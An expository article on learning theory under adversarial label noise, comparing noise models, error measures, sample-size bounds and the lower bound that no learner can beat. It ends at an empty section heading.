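# Adversarial label noise in agnostic learning: what an adversary with a budget can do and what no learner can prevent

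## The learning problem and two ways to count errors

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from examples and how much data and computing time it needs. In adversarial label noise, a standard complication, the program (the learner) receives labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", after an opponent who wants it to fail has changed some of the labels. This opponent is called the adversary, and its noise budget, written η (eta), is the largest fraction of the labels or examples it may corrupt. For example, a spam filter that learns from users' reports faces this problem when spammers file false reports. In agnostic learning, a closely related problem, the learner assumes nothing about the source of the labels and aims only to predict them almost as well as the best rule of some known kind.

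### Learning from honest labels

The basic model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, has no adversary. Servedio (2025) describes its parts in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Inputs come from a probability distribution that the learner does not know. A target rule c∗, also unknown to the learner, gives every possible input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner does know a concept class C, a collection of rules that includes the target. It receives a sample of inputs drawn independently from the distribution, each with its correct label, and uses the sample to produce a hypothesis, its own rule for labelling new inputs from the same distribution. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it labels such an input differently from the target.

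Thresholds on a line are about the simplest useful class. An exam with a secret pass mark is one example. The inputs are scores, the labels are pass or fail, and every rule in the class has the form "pass at t or above, fail below t". The learner sees a list of scores with their results and has to work out t.

Valiant's criterion for success, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, the learner's hypothesis has error at most ε. This must hold for every target in the class and every distribution over the inputs. Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general. As Servedio explains, an exactly correct hypothesis might require the learner to see every rare case, and any sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

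A learner can set the pass mark at the lowest passing score in its sample. Its only mistakes are then to fail people who scored between the true mark and the one it chose. Suppose a range of scores starting at the true mark has probability ε. If the sample includes a score in that range, the error is at most ε. The chance that m independent draws all miss the range is (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples suffice, whatever the distribution of scores.

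The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how rich a class is, and richer classes need more data. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A pass mark can be set to pass or fail any single score, but no pass mark will pass the lower of two scores and fail the higher, so the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. Rules that pass everything between two cut-offs have VC dimension 2, because they can label two scores in all four ways but can never pass the outer two of three scores and fail the middle one. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, note that the VC dimension characterises how many examples PAC learning takes, and that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable in any amount of time unless the learner may decide as it goes how many examples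 to draw.

Most of the theory uses one general method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If the learner has seen a fail at 4, a pass at 7 and a pass at 9, ERM can choose any pass mark above 4 and no higher than 7. When all the labels are correct, the target rule fits them, so ERM always finds a rule that fits the whole sample. For a finite class, a rule with error above ε has at most an e^(−εm) chance of fitting m examples. Summing this over all the rules and requiring the total to be at most δ shows that (1/ε)·(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough, where |C| is the number of rules. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are eleven pass marks that differ in effect, counting the one that nobody reaches. For the same ε and δ, the formula gives 141 examples, which is somewhat more than the tailor-made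 argument gives, but it holds for any eleven rules. Servedio cautions that a rule that fits can be computationally hard to find even when one exists.

### Learning when no rule fits

All of this assumes that the target belongs to a known class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) set out to drop that assumption in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*. They chose the word "agnostic", from a root that means "not known", because the designer of a learning algorithm may have no prior knowledge about the target. They built on David Haussler's 1992 work, which generalised the PAC model through statistical decision theory and studied how much data learning then needs, but not how much computing time.

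In the agnostic model each example is a pair (x, y) from an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and labels. The same x may turn up with label 0 one day and label 1 the next. Since there may be no true rule to approximate, the yardstick is the best that any rule in the class can do:

OPT = the minimum, over all rules c in C, of Pr[c(x) ≠ y]

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1−δ, its hypothesis h satisfies Pr[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ OPT + ε. The hypothesis need not belong to C. If every label were an independent fair coin toss, every hypothesis would have error one half, so OPT would be one half and any hypothesis would meet the standard. When OPT = 0, the definition reduces to the PAC model, as *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) notes.

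ERM still works here, but it needs more examples. The learner can no longer throw out a rule at its first mistake, because the best rule makes mistakes too. It has to compare rates of disagreement, which it can only estimate from the sample. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that a large enough sample makes the observed disagreement of each rule a good estimate of its true disagreement, and that the rule with the lowest observed rate then cannot be much worse than the best one. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the chosen rule is within ε of OPT. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that (2/ε²)·ln(2|C|/δ) examples are enough. For the eleven pass marks, with ε and δ as before, this is about 6,160 examples instead of 141. The change from 1/ε to 1/ε² accounts for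 most of the difference.

### Clean error and noisy error

With adversarial label noise, there is a true target in a known class, as in PAC learning, but the labels need not fit any rule in that class, as in agnostic learning. A hypothesis therefore has two errors. Its clean error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh input, Pr[h(x) ≠ c∗(x)]. Its noisy error is the probability that it disagrees with the possibly corrupted label of a fresh example, Pr[h(x) ≠ y].

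In the exam example, scores run from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the true pass mark is 6. The adversary may corrupt the result for one of the ten scores, and it changes the result for 7 from pass to fail.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True result | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Corrupted result | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

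No pass mark fits the corrupted row, because it has a pass at 6 and a fail at 7. The candidates near the target compare as follows.

| Pass mark of the hypothesis | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Clean error | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

OPT is 0.1, and a pass mark of 8 attains it. That hypothesis is optimal by the agnostic standard, and ERM may well return it, because it ties with the target. Yet it disagrees with the target on two scores out of ten. A pass mark of 7 fits the corrupted labels worse but is closer to the target, so the two errors rank these hypotheses in opposite orders. More data will not help, since a larger sample only reflects the corrupted labels more accurately. For any hypothesis, the error on the corrupted labels and the error against the target never differ by more than the fraction of corrupted labels,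 here 0.1, because only a changed label can make a prediction count as an error in one and not the other.

Diochnos gives an example in which ERM strictly prefers the wrong rule, without a tie like the one between 6 and 8. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the class consists of the rules whose label depends only on the number of ones in the string. Each rule therefore assigns a single label to each layer, the set of strings with the same number of ones. The adversary picks layers that together hold slightly more than ε of the probability and flips just over half of the labels in each, or a little more than ε/2 of all labels. ERM picks the majority label in every layer, so it returns the opposite of the target on all the attacked layers. For large n and a large enough sample, its clean error is at least ε. Its noisy error is less than half the total probability of those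 layers, and lower than the target's noisy error.

Which error matters depends on what the labels represent. Kearns and Schapire separate noise, which a learner should filter out to recover an underlying rule, from uncertainty that is part of the thing being studied. One of their examples of such uncertainty is college admissions, where a borderline applicant's fate may depend on which officer reads the file. There is no hidden correct answer in that case, so the sensible aim is to predict the college's decision, and noisy error measures how well a learner does that. If someone has tampered with an exam register, however, the examiner wants to recover the real pass mark, and only clean error measures success at that. A learner can estimate noisy error by testing on examples it has held back, but it cannot estimate clean error this way unless some of those labels are known to be uncorrupted.

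Much apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mixing the two ways of counting errors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes an adversary that commits in advance to a corrupted labelling at distance η from the target. ERM then achieves the optimal error of about η against the corrupted labels, but the same method on the same data can be wrong on about 2η of the inputs when measured against the target. One paper can therefore correctly call ERM optimal while another correctly says it can be improved.

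Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Diochnos uses "risk" for the comparison with honest labels and "disagreement rate" when the labels may be corrupt; his learners train on noisy examples and are evaluated on honest ones. Kearns and colleagues had already noted that research on malicious errors, in which an adversary produces some of the examples, seeks a good approximation to the underlying target, whereas their own criterion uses the observed labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) assumes random labels with no underlying labelling function, but still counts mistakes against a "true target", its term for the rule with the least error on the noisy labels. In the exam example, both 6 and 8 would be true targets in this sense.

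### Deterministic and randomised hypotheses

Every hypothesis so far has been deterministic, meaning that it assigns one fixed label to each input. A randomised hypothesis gives each label a probability, much as a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, the example that opens Kearns and Schapire's paper. Its error is the probability of a mistake over both the draw of the input and its own random choice of label.

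Randomising a hypothesis's answers does not reduce its noisy error. Suppose an input has label 1 in 70% of cases. A hypothesis that always answers 1 is wrong 30% of the time, while one that answers 1 with probability 0.7 is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The error rate of a randomised answer is a weighted average of the error rates of the two fixed answers, so the better fixed answer does at least as well.

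Clean error is different because the learner does not know which target it faces. The corrupted exam results would look the same if the true pass mark were 8 and the adversary had turned the result at 6 into a pass. A learner that answers 6 or 8 risks a clean error of 0.2. It can hedge by tossing a fair coin for scores 6 and 7, which gives it a clean error of 0.1 in either case. In this example, a pass mark of 7 does equally well without a coin, since it is wrong on exactly one of the two scores whichever target is true.

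That workaround fails if a fifth of all candidates have exactly the same score and the adversary corrupts half of their results. Passes and fails are then equally common at that score, and a deterministic hypothesis must choose one label for all of these candidates. Its clean error is 0 if it guesses right and 0.2 if it guesses wrong. Only the coin flip still guarantees an error of 0.1. Theorists call such an input a heavy point, and Blanc shows that heavy points are the only obstacle of this sort. Without them, a learner can round a randomised hypothesis to a deterministic one with nearly the same error.

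## What the adversary may change, and which restrictions make its noise harmless

In the exam example, an adversary that corrupted one score in ten could lead ERM to a pass mark that was wrong on two scores in ten, and more data did not help. If a clerk had instead miscopied a random tenth of the results, ERM would have recovered the true pass mark from a large enough sample. The share of wrong labels is the same in both cases, so the harm an adversary can do depends on the rules for how it may use its budget as much as on the budget's size.

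### Four choices that define an adversary

The noise models in the literature differ in what the adversary may alter, who selects the examples it alters, when it must commit to its changes, and how its budget is counted.

Some adversaries can alter only labels, like a spammer who mislabels real emails. Others can replace the whole example, both input and label, like a spammer who also writes the emails he reports.

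The examples to be corrupted may be chosen at random or by the adversary. A spammer who has hijacked a random tenth of the user accounts can falsify only the reports from those accounts, whereas one who has broken into the database of reports can choose which to falsify. Diochnos uses "noise" only for models in which the examples are chosen at random, and "poisoning attack" for those in which the adversary chooses them, but the traditional names of the models don't reflect this distinction.

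Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, distinguish an oblivious adversary, which chooses its corruptions before the sample is drawn, from an adaptive one, which sees the sample first. They prove that a learner can cancel the adaptive adversary's advantage by drawing a polynomially larger sample and training on a random part of it. An adversary that sees the examples one at a time, knowing past examples but not future ones, falls between the two.

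Seven standard models combine these choices. All start from honest examples, in which the input x comes from the unknown distribution and the label is c∗(x).

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, flips each label independently with the same probability η, below one half, so no adversary is involved. Massart noise, named after Pascal Massart, gives each input x its own flip probability η(x), which must stay below a fixed bound under one half. In malicious classification noise, the adversary gains control of each example's label with probability η. It can then flip the label or leave it alone, and may take earlier examples into account.

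In agnostic noise, also called adversarial label noise, the adversary fixes a corrupted, possibly randomised labelling f in advance, and the learner receives examples (x, f(x)). The only condition is that f differs from the target with probability at most η. In nasty classification noise, the adaptive counterpart, the adversary sees the whole sample and then chooses which η-fraction of the labels to flip.

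The last two models let the adversary change inputs as well as labels. In malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, coin flips again select the examples, and the adversary may replace each selected one with any input and any label. In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which η-fraction to replace. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lets this adversary use its knowledge of the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm.

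| Model | May alter | Who selects the examples | When the adversary commits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Chance | It has no choice to make | Every label flips with probability η |
| Massart noise | Labels | Chance, at rates that vary with the input | Before the sample | Flip probability under a bound below ½ at every input |
| Malicious classification noise | Labels | Chance | As each example arrives | Each label is open to change with probability η |
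| Agnostic noise | Labels | Adversary | Before the sample | Overall probability of a wrong label at most η |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels | Adversary | After seeing the whole sample | About ηn labels in a sample of n |
| Malicious noise | Inputs and labels | Chance | As each example arrives | Each example is open to change with probability η |
| Nasty noise | Inputs and labels | Adversary | After seeing the whole sample | About ηn examples in a sample of n |

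In both malicious and nasty noise, the adversary writes about an η-fraction of the data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that a malicious adversary can only add bad examples to a clean sample. The honest examples that remain are still a fair random sample, because coin flips decided which ones were removed. A nasty adversary also chooses what to remove. If 3% of candidates score exactly 6 and the budget is 5%, a nasty adversary can delete all of them, while a malicious adversary leaves about 95% of them in place and can at most add examples with the same score and the opposite label. A learner that sees both a pass and a fail for the same score can tell that someone has tampered with one of them, but it has no such evidence if the honest examples have been deleted.

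A learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate η also tolerates the other six noise models in the table at that rate, provided that the nasty adversary's budget follows the binomial rule described below.

### Counting the budget

For an oblivious adversary that changes only labels, the rule concerns a single quantity, the target's noisy error. The adversary may flip any labels it likes, as long as the target's error on the corrupted labels stays within the budget:

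Pr[y ≠ c∗(x)] ≤ η

The target belongs to the concept class and has noisy error at most η, so the best rule in the class does too, and OPT ≤ η. Conversely, if OPT ≤ η, some rule in the class disagrees with at most an η share of the labels, and an adversary with budget η could have produced these labels with that rule as the target. To the learner, assuming that an adversary with budget η corrupted the labels is therefore equivalent to assuming that OPT ≤ η, which is why agnostic learning and adversarial label noise share so much theory.

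The promise only puts an upper bound on OPT, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the labels are correct. In the exam, an adversary with budget 0.1 could change every pass at score 6 to a fail. The results would then fit a pass mark of 7 perfectly and OPT would be 0, although a tenth of the results would be false.

Blanc and Valiant express such rules as a cost function. For label noise, leaving an example alone costs 0, changing its label costs 1/η, and changing its input costs infinity, so inputs cannot be changed. An oblivious adversary may choose any corrupted distribution with an expected cost of at most 1 per example. An adaptive adversary may make any changes to the sample with an average cost of at most 1 per example. At η = 0.1, each flip costs 10, so the adaptive adversary can flip at most ten labels in a sample of 100. For nasty noise, any change to an example costs 1/η.

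A limit on the distribution does not fix the number of wrong labels in a sample. Suppose the adversary falsifies the result of every candidate who scores 7, and a tenth of candidates do. Among 1,000 candidates, the number of false results has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 85 or 115 would not be unusual. Bshouty and colleagues kept this variation for the adversary that sees the sample by requiring the number of examples it modifies to follow the binomial distribution with parameters n and η, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η.

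The binomial requirement applies over all samples taken together, so the adversary may change more than ηn examples in some samples if it changes fewer in others. It can make the most changes in the samples where they do the most damage. The requirement is meant to let an adaptive adversary imitate any oblivious one exactly, by flipping each label with the probability that the oblivious adversary's labelling prescribes.

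This is no longer quite true under a hard cap. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, let the adaptive adversary change at most ηn examples, rounded down, in every sample of n, and illustrate the effect with a sample of ten. Suppose the honest data are all zeros and η = 0.1. Under the cap, the corrupted sample contains at most one 1, but an oblivious adversary that makes a tenth of the distribution equal to 1 produces two or more in about 26% of samples.

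A cap on the number of flips needs a rule for attacks that exceed it. Under the simplest rule, the adversary plans its flips and makes none of them if there are more than ηn. With the attack on score 7 and η = 0.1, the plan would fail in nearly half of all samples, because the number of candidates with that score exceeds its average, ηn, about that often. If the adversary instead plans to falsify only nine in ten of the results at score 7, it expects to change 9% of the labels, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding 10% by e^(−2n·0.01²). For n = 25,000 this is less than 1%. The learner then sees almost exactly what it would see if the labels came from a fixed corrupted distribution, and the adversary has given up only one percentage point of its budget.

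In large samples, the three ways of counting give nearly the same result, because a binomial count differs from ηn by a fraction of the sample that shrinks like 1/√n. The choice matters mainly for small samples and for exact statements, such as the claim that an adaptive adversary can do anything an oblivious one can. Blanc and colleagues (2022) use the fixed cap and explain how to extend their results to random budgets.

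An adaptive adversary corrupts a particular sample and does not define corrupted labels for fresh inputs, so the noisy error on a fresh example is undefined. The promise therefore applies only to the sample, where the target disagrees with at most about an η fraction of the labels. The learner is then judged by its clean error.

### Random flips preserve the ranking

Under random classification noise, a short calculation connects the two errors. A hypothesis h disagrees with a noisy label in one of two ways. Either the label is honest and h is wrong about the target, or the label is false and h is right. Because the flips are independent of everything else, the probabilities multiply:

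noisy error = (1−η) · clean error + η · (1 − clean error) = η + (1−2η) · clean error

The noise multiplies each hypothesis's clean error by 1−2η and then adds η. Since η is below one half, 1−2η is positive, so the noise shrinks the differences between hypotheses' errors but keeps their order. Diochnos, who gives this proof, notes that it does not require the target to belong to the learner's hypothesis class.

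If every exam result flips with probability 0.1, the pass marks from the previous example compare as follows.

| Pass mark of the hypothesis | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noisy error, random flips | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Noisy error, adversary changes score 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In both noisy rows, a tenth of the labels are false. The true pass mark of 6 still scores highest under random flips, but the adversary's flips make 8 score just as high.

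The squeezing has a price in data. Call a hypothesis bad if its clean error is at least ε. The target has noisy error η, and every bad hypothesis has noisy error at least η + ε(1−2η). If the sample estimates every noisy error to within half of this gap, ERM cannot prefer a bad hypothesis to the target. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single estimate misses by ε(1−2η)/2 or more with probability at most 2·e^(−mε²(1−2η)²/2). The learner needs this to be at most δ/|H|, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, so that the total over all of them is at most δ. Solving for m gives

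m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²)

For the eleven pass marks, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this comes to about 9,620 examples. The agnostic bound for the same class was about 6,160, but it guaranteed only a noisy error near OPT, while this one guarantees a clean error below 5%. At η = 0.4 the formula gives about 154,000 examples, and the number grows without limit as η approaches one half, where every label is a fair coin toss. Random noise of this sort increases the number of examples needed but sets no lower limit on the clean error.

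Diochnos reports that Laird later showed that the required sample size can grow as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². This is possible because examples on which the target and a bad hypothesis agree, including those with false labels, add equally to both error counts. Where the two disagree, each label matches the target with probability 1−η, so the learner needs only enough of these examples to see which one most labels match.

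The formula contains η, which the learner may not know. The learner needs η only to choose the sample size, and any upper bound on η below one half is enough. Angluin and Laird gave a procedure for finding such a bound. The learner guesses 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. For each guess it draws a fresh, larger sample and finds the lowest rate at which any rule in the class disagrees with the labels. It stops when this rate is below the guess by at least half of the guess's distance from 1/2. For the eleven pass marks and a true rate of 0.3, the procedure stops by the third guess with probability above 99%, after at most about 6,400 examples.

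This procedure works because the target's noisy error is exactly η and no rule can do better, so the lowest disagreement rate estimates η. The same procedure can be badly wrong against an adversary that picks its own labels. When the adversary falsifies the results at score 6, the lowest disagreement rate is zero, although the true corruption rate is 10%.

### When the adversary decides but chance selects

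Robert Sloan proved that ERM needs no more examples under malicious classification noise than under random noise, and the formula for m is unchanged. This holds even though the malicious adversary knows the target, remembers the earlier examples, and can decide in each case whether a false label would serve its purpose. Diochnos presents the argument, which compares this adversary with one that has no discretion.

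Suppose we toss the coin for every label in a sample and flip each label whose coin lands heads. The sample then has ordinary random classification noise, so with probability at least 1−δ the target disagrees with fewer labels than any bad hypothesis does. The adversary can only undo some of these flips. Each time it restores an original label, the target's count of disagreements falls by one. If a bad hypothesis agrees with the target on that input, its count also falls by one, and the gap between the two counts stays the same. If it disagrees with the target there, its count rises by one, and the gap grows by two. The gap never shrinks, so ERM still cannot choose a bad hypothesis.

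With 10,000 examples, η = 0.1 and a hypothesis whose clean error is 0.05, flipping every selected label typically leaves the target disagreeing with about 1,000 labels and the hypothesis with about 1,400. About 50 of the 1,000 false labels fall on inputs where the hypothesis and the target disagree. If the adversary restores those 50, the counts become 950 and 1,450, and the target's lead grows from 400 to 500. If it restores the other 950 instead, the counts become 50 and 450, and the lead stays at 400. The adversary's best strategy is to flip every label it can, which makes it no worse than random noise. Diochnos calls this something of a naming paradox, since "malicious" noise produces fewer wrong labels than random noise.

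The argument also holds if the adversary sees all the inputs and coin tosses before deciding which labels to restore. If the first, fully flipped sample is good, the target keeps its lead whichever labels the adversary restores. The learner is protected because the coin, not the adversary, selects the examples whose labels can be flipped.

This protection holds only if the adversary cannot change the inputs. Suppose that 5% of candidates score 7 and that the adversary may completely rewrite a random 5% of the examples, as in malicious noise. In a sample of 1,000, about 47 or 48 unaltered candidates with a score of 7 remain, all marked as passes. The adversary can turn its roughly 50 examples into candidates who scored 7 and failed. Most of the records at that score are then false, even though the adversary could not choose which examples to corrupt. By moving inputs, it can concentrate its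 corruption on one score, and for malicious noise, too, no amount of data reveals the correct label there.

### When the adversary selects the labels

An adversary that may only flip labels can achieve the same concentration if it selects the examples itself. The bit-string example from Diochnos shows how small a budget this needs. Its rules are symmetric functions, which give all strings in the same layer the same label.

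Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 bits and ε is 0.1. Even the most common layer, with 5,000 ones, holds only about 0.8% of all strings. The thirteen middle layers together hold about 10.3%. If the adversary flips slightly more than half of the labels in each of them, it corrupts about 5.2% of all labels, and ERM returns a hypothesis that is wrong on all 10.3%. The strings must be long because the adversary can only make ERM wrong on whole layers. If each layer held a large share of the inputs, the adversary might have to corrupt more labels than it needs to reach its goal.

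An adversary that sees the clean sample only has to count the examples in each of the thirteen layers and flip the labels of a strict majority in each. Diochnos bounds the sample size above which this almost certainly stays within the budget. Adapted to these numbers, with a budget of 6%, his calculation gives success in at least 99% of samples once they contain about 44,000 examples. Contrary to the usual pattern, more data helps the adversary. A small sample may happen to contain so many strings from the attacked layers that the attack exceeds the budget, but in a larger sample the share of labels it must flip is predictable.

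At the same rate of 5.2%, random classification noise falsifies about 5.2% of the labels in every layer, so most labels in each layer remain correct. A malicious classification adversary can do no better, because it can change only randomly selected labels, about 5.2% of each layer. It would need a rate close to one half to make most of a layer's labels false. An adversary that chooses which labels to change can leave 90% of the strings untouched and make all its changes in the other 10%, where it falsifies labels at roughly ten times the average rate, or about 52%.

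ERM fails on the example, and there is also a limit to what any other method can do. An adversary that selects the labels can make the data from two different targets look identical, and then no method can tell which target is the true one.

### Noise that leaves every input a truthful majority

Massart noise lies between these cases. The flip probability may vary from one input to another, as when human experts label easy cases reliably and hard ones almost at random, but it never reaches one half, so the true label is the more likely one at every input. Massart noise therefore limits the rate of corruption at each input, while agnostic noise limits only the average rate. The attack on score 7 breaks the Massart condition because it falsified every result at that score, even though only a tenth of all results were false.

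ERM tolerates Massart noise because a malicious classification adversary can reproduce that noise. Suppose the flip probabilities η(x) are at most η, and the adversary has access to each label with probability η. If it decides in advance to use its access at input x with probability η(x)/η, the label flips with probability η(x), exactly as in Massart noise. Massart noise is therefore a special case of malicious classification noise in which the adversary commits in advance, so the sample size that suffices for ERM under malicious classification noise also suffices under Massart noise.

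On an input x where h disagrees with the target, h mismatches the noisy label with probability 1−η(x) and the target mismatches it with probability η(x). On all other inputs the two do equally well. The noisy error of h therefore exceeds that of the target by the average, over all inputs, of a quantity that equals 1−2η(x) where they disagree and 0 elsewhere. Since every flip probability is at most η, this excess is at least (1−2η) times the clean error of h. So the target always has the lowest noisy error, and any rule whose noisy error is close to the target's must also have a small clean error.

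Massart noise leaves the target with the lowest noisy error but can change the order of the other rules. In the exam with a true pass mark of 6, suppose the results at scores 6 and 7 flip with probability 0.4 and all others are correct. The target's noisy error is 0.08. A pass mark of 8 is wrong at the two noisy scores and has noisy error 0.12. A pass mark of 5 is wrong only at score 5, where every label is correct, and has noisy error 0.18. Yet 8 makes twice as many real mistakes as 5. ERM over the whole class needs only the best rule, but a learner that had to choose between 5 and 8 by noisy error would choose wrongly.

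The boundary at one half is sharp. In the example with symmetric functions, if an adversary flips 49% of the labels in the thirteen layers, evenly over the strings, ERM needs more data but still finds the target given enough of it. At 51%, a difference of about 0.2% of all labels, the learner is wrong about every string in those layers.

A majority of honest labels at every input is enough for ERM, but a learner that knows more about the noise can sometimes succeed without this condition. Class-conditional noise has one flip rate for inputs whose true label is 0 and another for those whose true label is 1. The usual condition, as Diochnos explains, is that the two rates add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. Suppose a clerk records 60% of the true passes as fails and 10% of the true fails as passes. ERM chooses the rule that nobody passes, which has noisy error 0.25,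 against 0.35 for the true pass mark of 6. However, 10% of candidates below the true mark have a recorded pass, compared with 40% from the mark upwards, so a learner that looks for the jump will find it at 6. If the rates added up to exactly one, the two percentages would be equal and the recorded results would not distinguish true passes from true fails.

A different relaxation is Tsybakov noise, after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. It allows flip probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, as may happen for candidates right at the borderline, but it requires such inputs to be rare. In a common version, with parameters A > 0 and α between 0 and 1, the condition for every t between 0 and 1/2 is

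Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α))

As t shrinks, the condition covers only inputs whose labels are closer to a coin toss, and their total probability must shrink too. For example, with α = 1/2 and A = 2, at most 2% of inputs may have a flip probability of 0.49 or more.

The target still has the lowest noisy error, but its lead over a bad rule can be very small, because the adversary can concentrate flip probabilities near 1/2 on the inputs where that rule is wrong. Suppose the rule has clean error p. With α = 1/2 and A = 2, inputs with a flip probability of at least 1/2 − p/4 have total probability at most p/2. The rule's remaining mistakes therefore have probability at least p/2, and on each of them the target's advantage is at least 2·(p/4), so its overall lead is at least p²/4. At p = 0.05 this bound is 0.000625, compared with a lead of 0.04 when every label flips with probability 0.1.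 The crude estimate that gave 9,620 examples for random noise gives about 39 million here. Sharper methods need fewer, but the number of examples needed still rises steeply as inputs with flip probabilities near 1/2 become more common.

Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions don't bound computing time. ERM reaches the target under either condition if it can search the whole class, but for many classes no one knows a fast way to do that. For linear classifiers under Massart noise, the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs guarantees an error of at most η + ε on the noisy labels, which is weaker than finding the target.

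## Why no learner can tell two nearby targets apart

If an adversary can make two targets indistinguishable, every learner has a minimum worst-case error that depends on how far apart the two targets can be.

### The two-target argument

Let c₀ and c₁ be two rules in the class, and let D be the set of inputs that they label differently. Suppose D has probability 2η. The adversary replaces every label in D with the result of a fair coin toss and leaves the other labels alone. Whether the target is c₀ or c₁, this makes half of the labels in D false, which is η of all labels and exactly the budget. The learner receives unaltered inputs with random labels inside D and, outside D, the label on which the two rules agree, so the data have the same distribution under both targets.

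Take any hypothesis h and any input in D, and suppose that h gives this input the label 1 with probability p (0 or 1 if h is deterministic). One of the two rules says 1 there and the other says 0, so h is wrong with probability 1−p if the first is the target and with probability p if the second is. These add up to 1 at every input in D. Writing err(h, c) for the clean error of h when c is the target, this gives

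err(h, c₀) + err(h, c₁) ≥ 2η

so at least one of the two errors is η or more.

The hypothesis depends on the sample and perhaps on the learner's random choices. Because the data have the same distribution under both targets, so does the hypothesis, and the inequality still holds after averaging. Therefore, the learner's average clean error is at least η for at least one target. A hypothesis with error below η for one target also has error above η for the other, so no learner achieves error below η with probability above one half for both targets.

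In the exam with ten equally likely scores and η = 0.1, the pass marks 6 and 8 are such a pair. They differ only at scores 6 and 7, which a fifth of the candidates get, and the adversary decides each of those results by a coin toss. This turns about half of the passes at those scores into fails if the true mark is 6, and about half of the fails into passes if it is 8.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, called this technique the method of induced distributions, because the honest source and the adversary together induce the distribution that the learner sees. If the learner has to succeed for every distribution of inputs, the method applies to nearly every class, since it only needs two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. The proof puts probability 2η on the input where they disagree and the rest on the input where they agree. An exception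 is the class whose only rules are "everyone passes" and "everyone fails". These disagree everywhere, so the adversary would have to falsify half of all labels to hide which one is true.

### A single heavy point doubles the loss

The bound of η holds for every hypothesis, randomised or not. For deterministic hypotheses, the adversary can raise it to 2η if the targets differ only at a single point to which D gives probability 2η. A deterministic hypothesis is either always or never wrong at that point. Since the data do not favour either label, the learner's error is 2η with probability at least one half for one of the targets. Bshouty and colleagues used this construction to prove that no algorithm can get its error below 2η for any non-trivial class. Their proof is for nasty noise, but its adversary never changes an input and can toss its coins in advance, so the bound also holds for nasty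 classification noise and agnostic noise.

A learner that tosses one coin to choose between c₀ and c₁ still outputs a deterministic hypothesis, whose error is η on average but 0 or 2η in any single run. If the hypothesis instead tosses a fresh coin for every candidate with the disputed score, its error is η in every run.

The 2η bound is the relevant limit when someone must commit to one answer. An examiner, for example, cannot decide at random which of two candidates with the same score passes. Blanc finds the bound unsatisfactory because it lets the adversary draw labels at random but forbids the learner to do the same. That is a fair complaint about prediction in general, but it has little force in cases like the examiner's.

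### What more data, computation or knowledge would add

Every further example has the same distribution under both targets. With a million exam records, the learner could determine very precisely that results at scores 6 and 7 are coin tosses, but not whether these replaced passes or fails. Unlimited computing time does not help either. If the learner starts with even odds on the two targets, Bayes' rule leaves it with even odds after any sample.

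Knowing η helps a little. The target's noisy error is at most η, so given enough data the learner can discard every rule with a higher noisy error. It cannot discard any of the others, because an adversary with budget η could have produced the same labels with any of them as the target. Any two of the remaining rules disagree with each other on at most a 2η share of the inputs, since each disagrees with at most an η share of the labels. The learner therefore does best to choose a hypothesis that is not far from any remaining rule. ERM instead returns the rule that fits best, which may be far from some of the others.

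Knowing the adversary's exact strategy does not help the learner, because the adversary decides every result at scores 6 and 7 by a coin toss whichever target is true. Only information that distinguishes the two targets can help. If the learner knew that the adversary never turns a fail into a pass, the passes at score 6 would prove that the mark is not 8. If past exams showed that a mark of 6 is ten times as common as a mark of 8, the learner could answer 6 and usually be right. But this would not satisfy the PAC criterion, which requires success for every target in the class.

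### The argument under a hard cap

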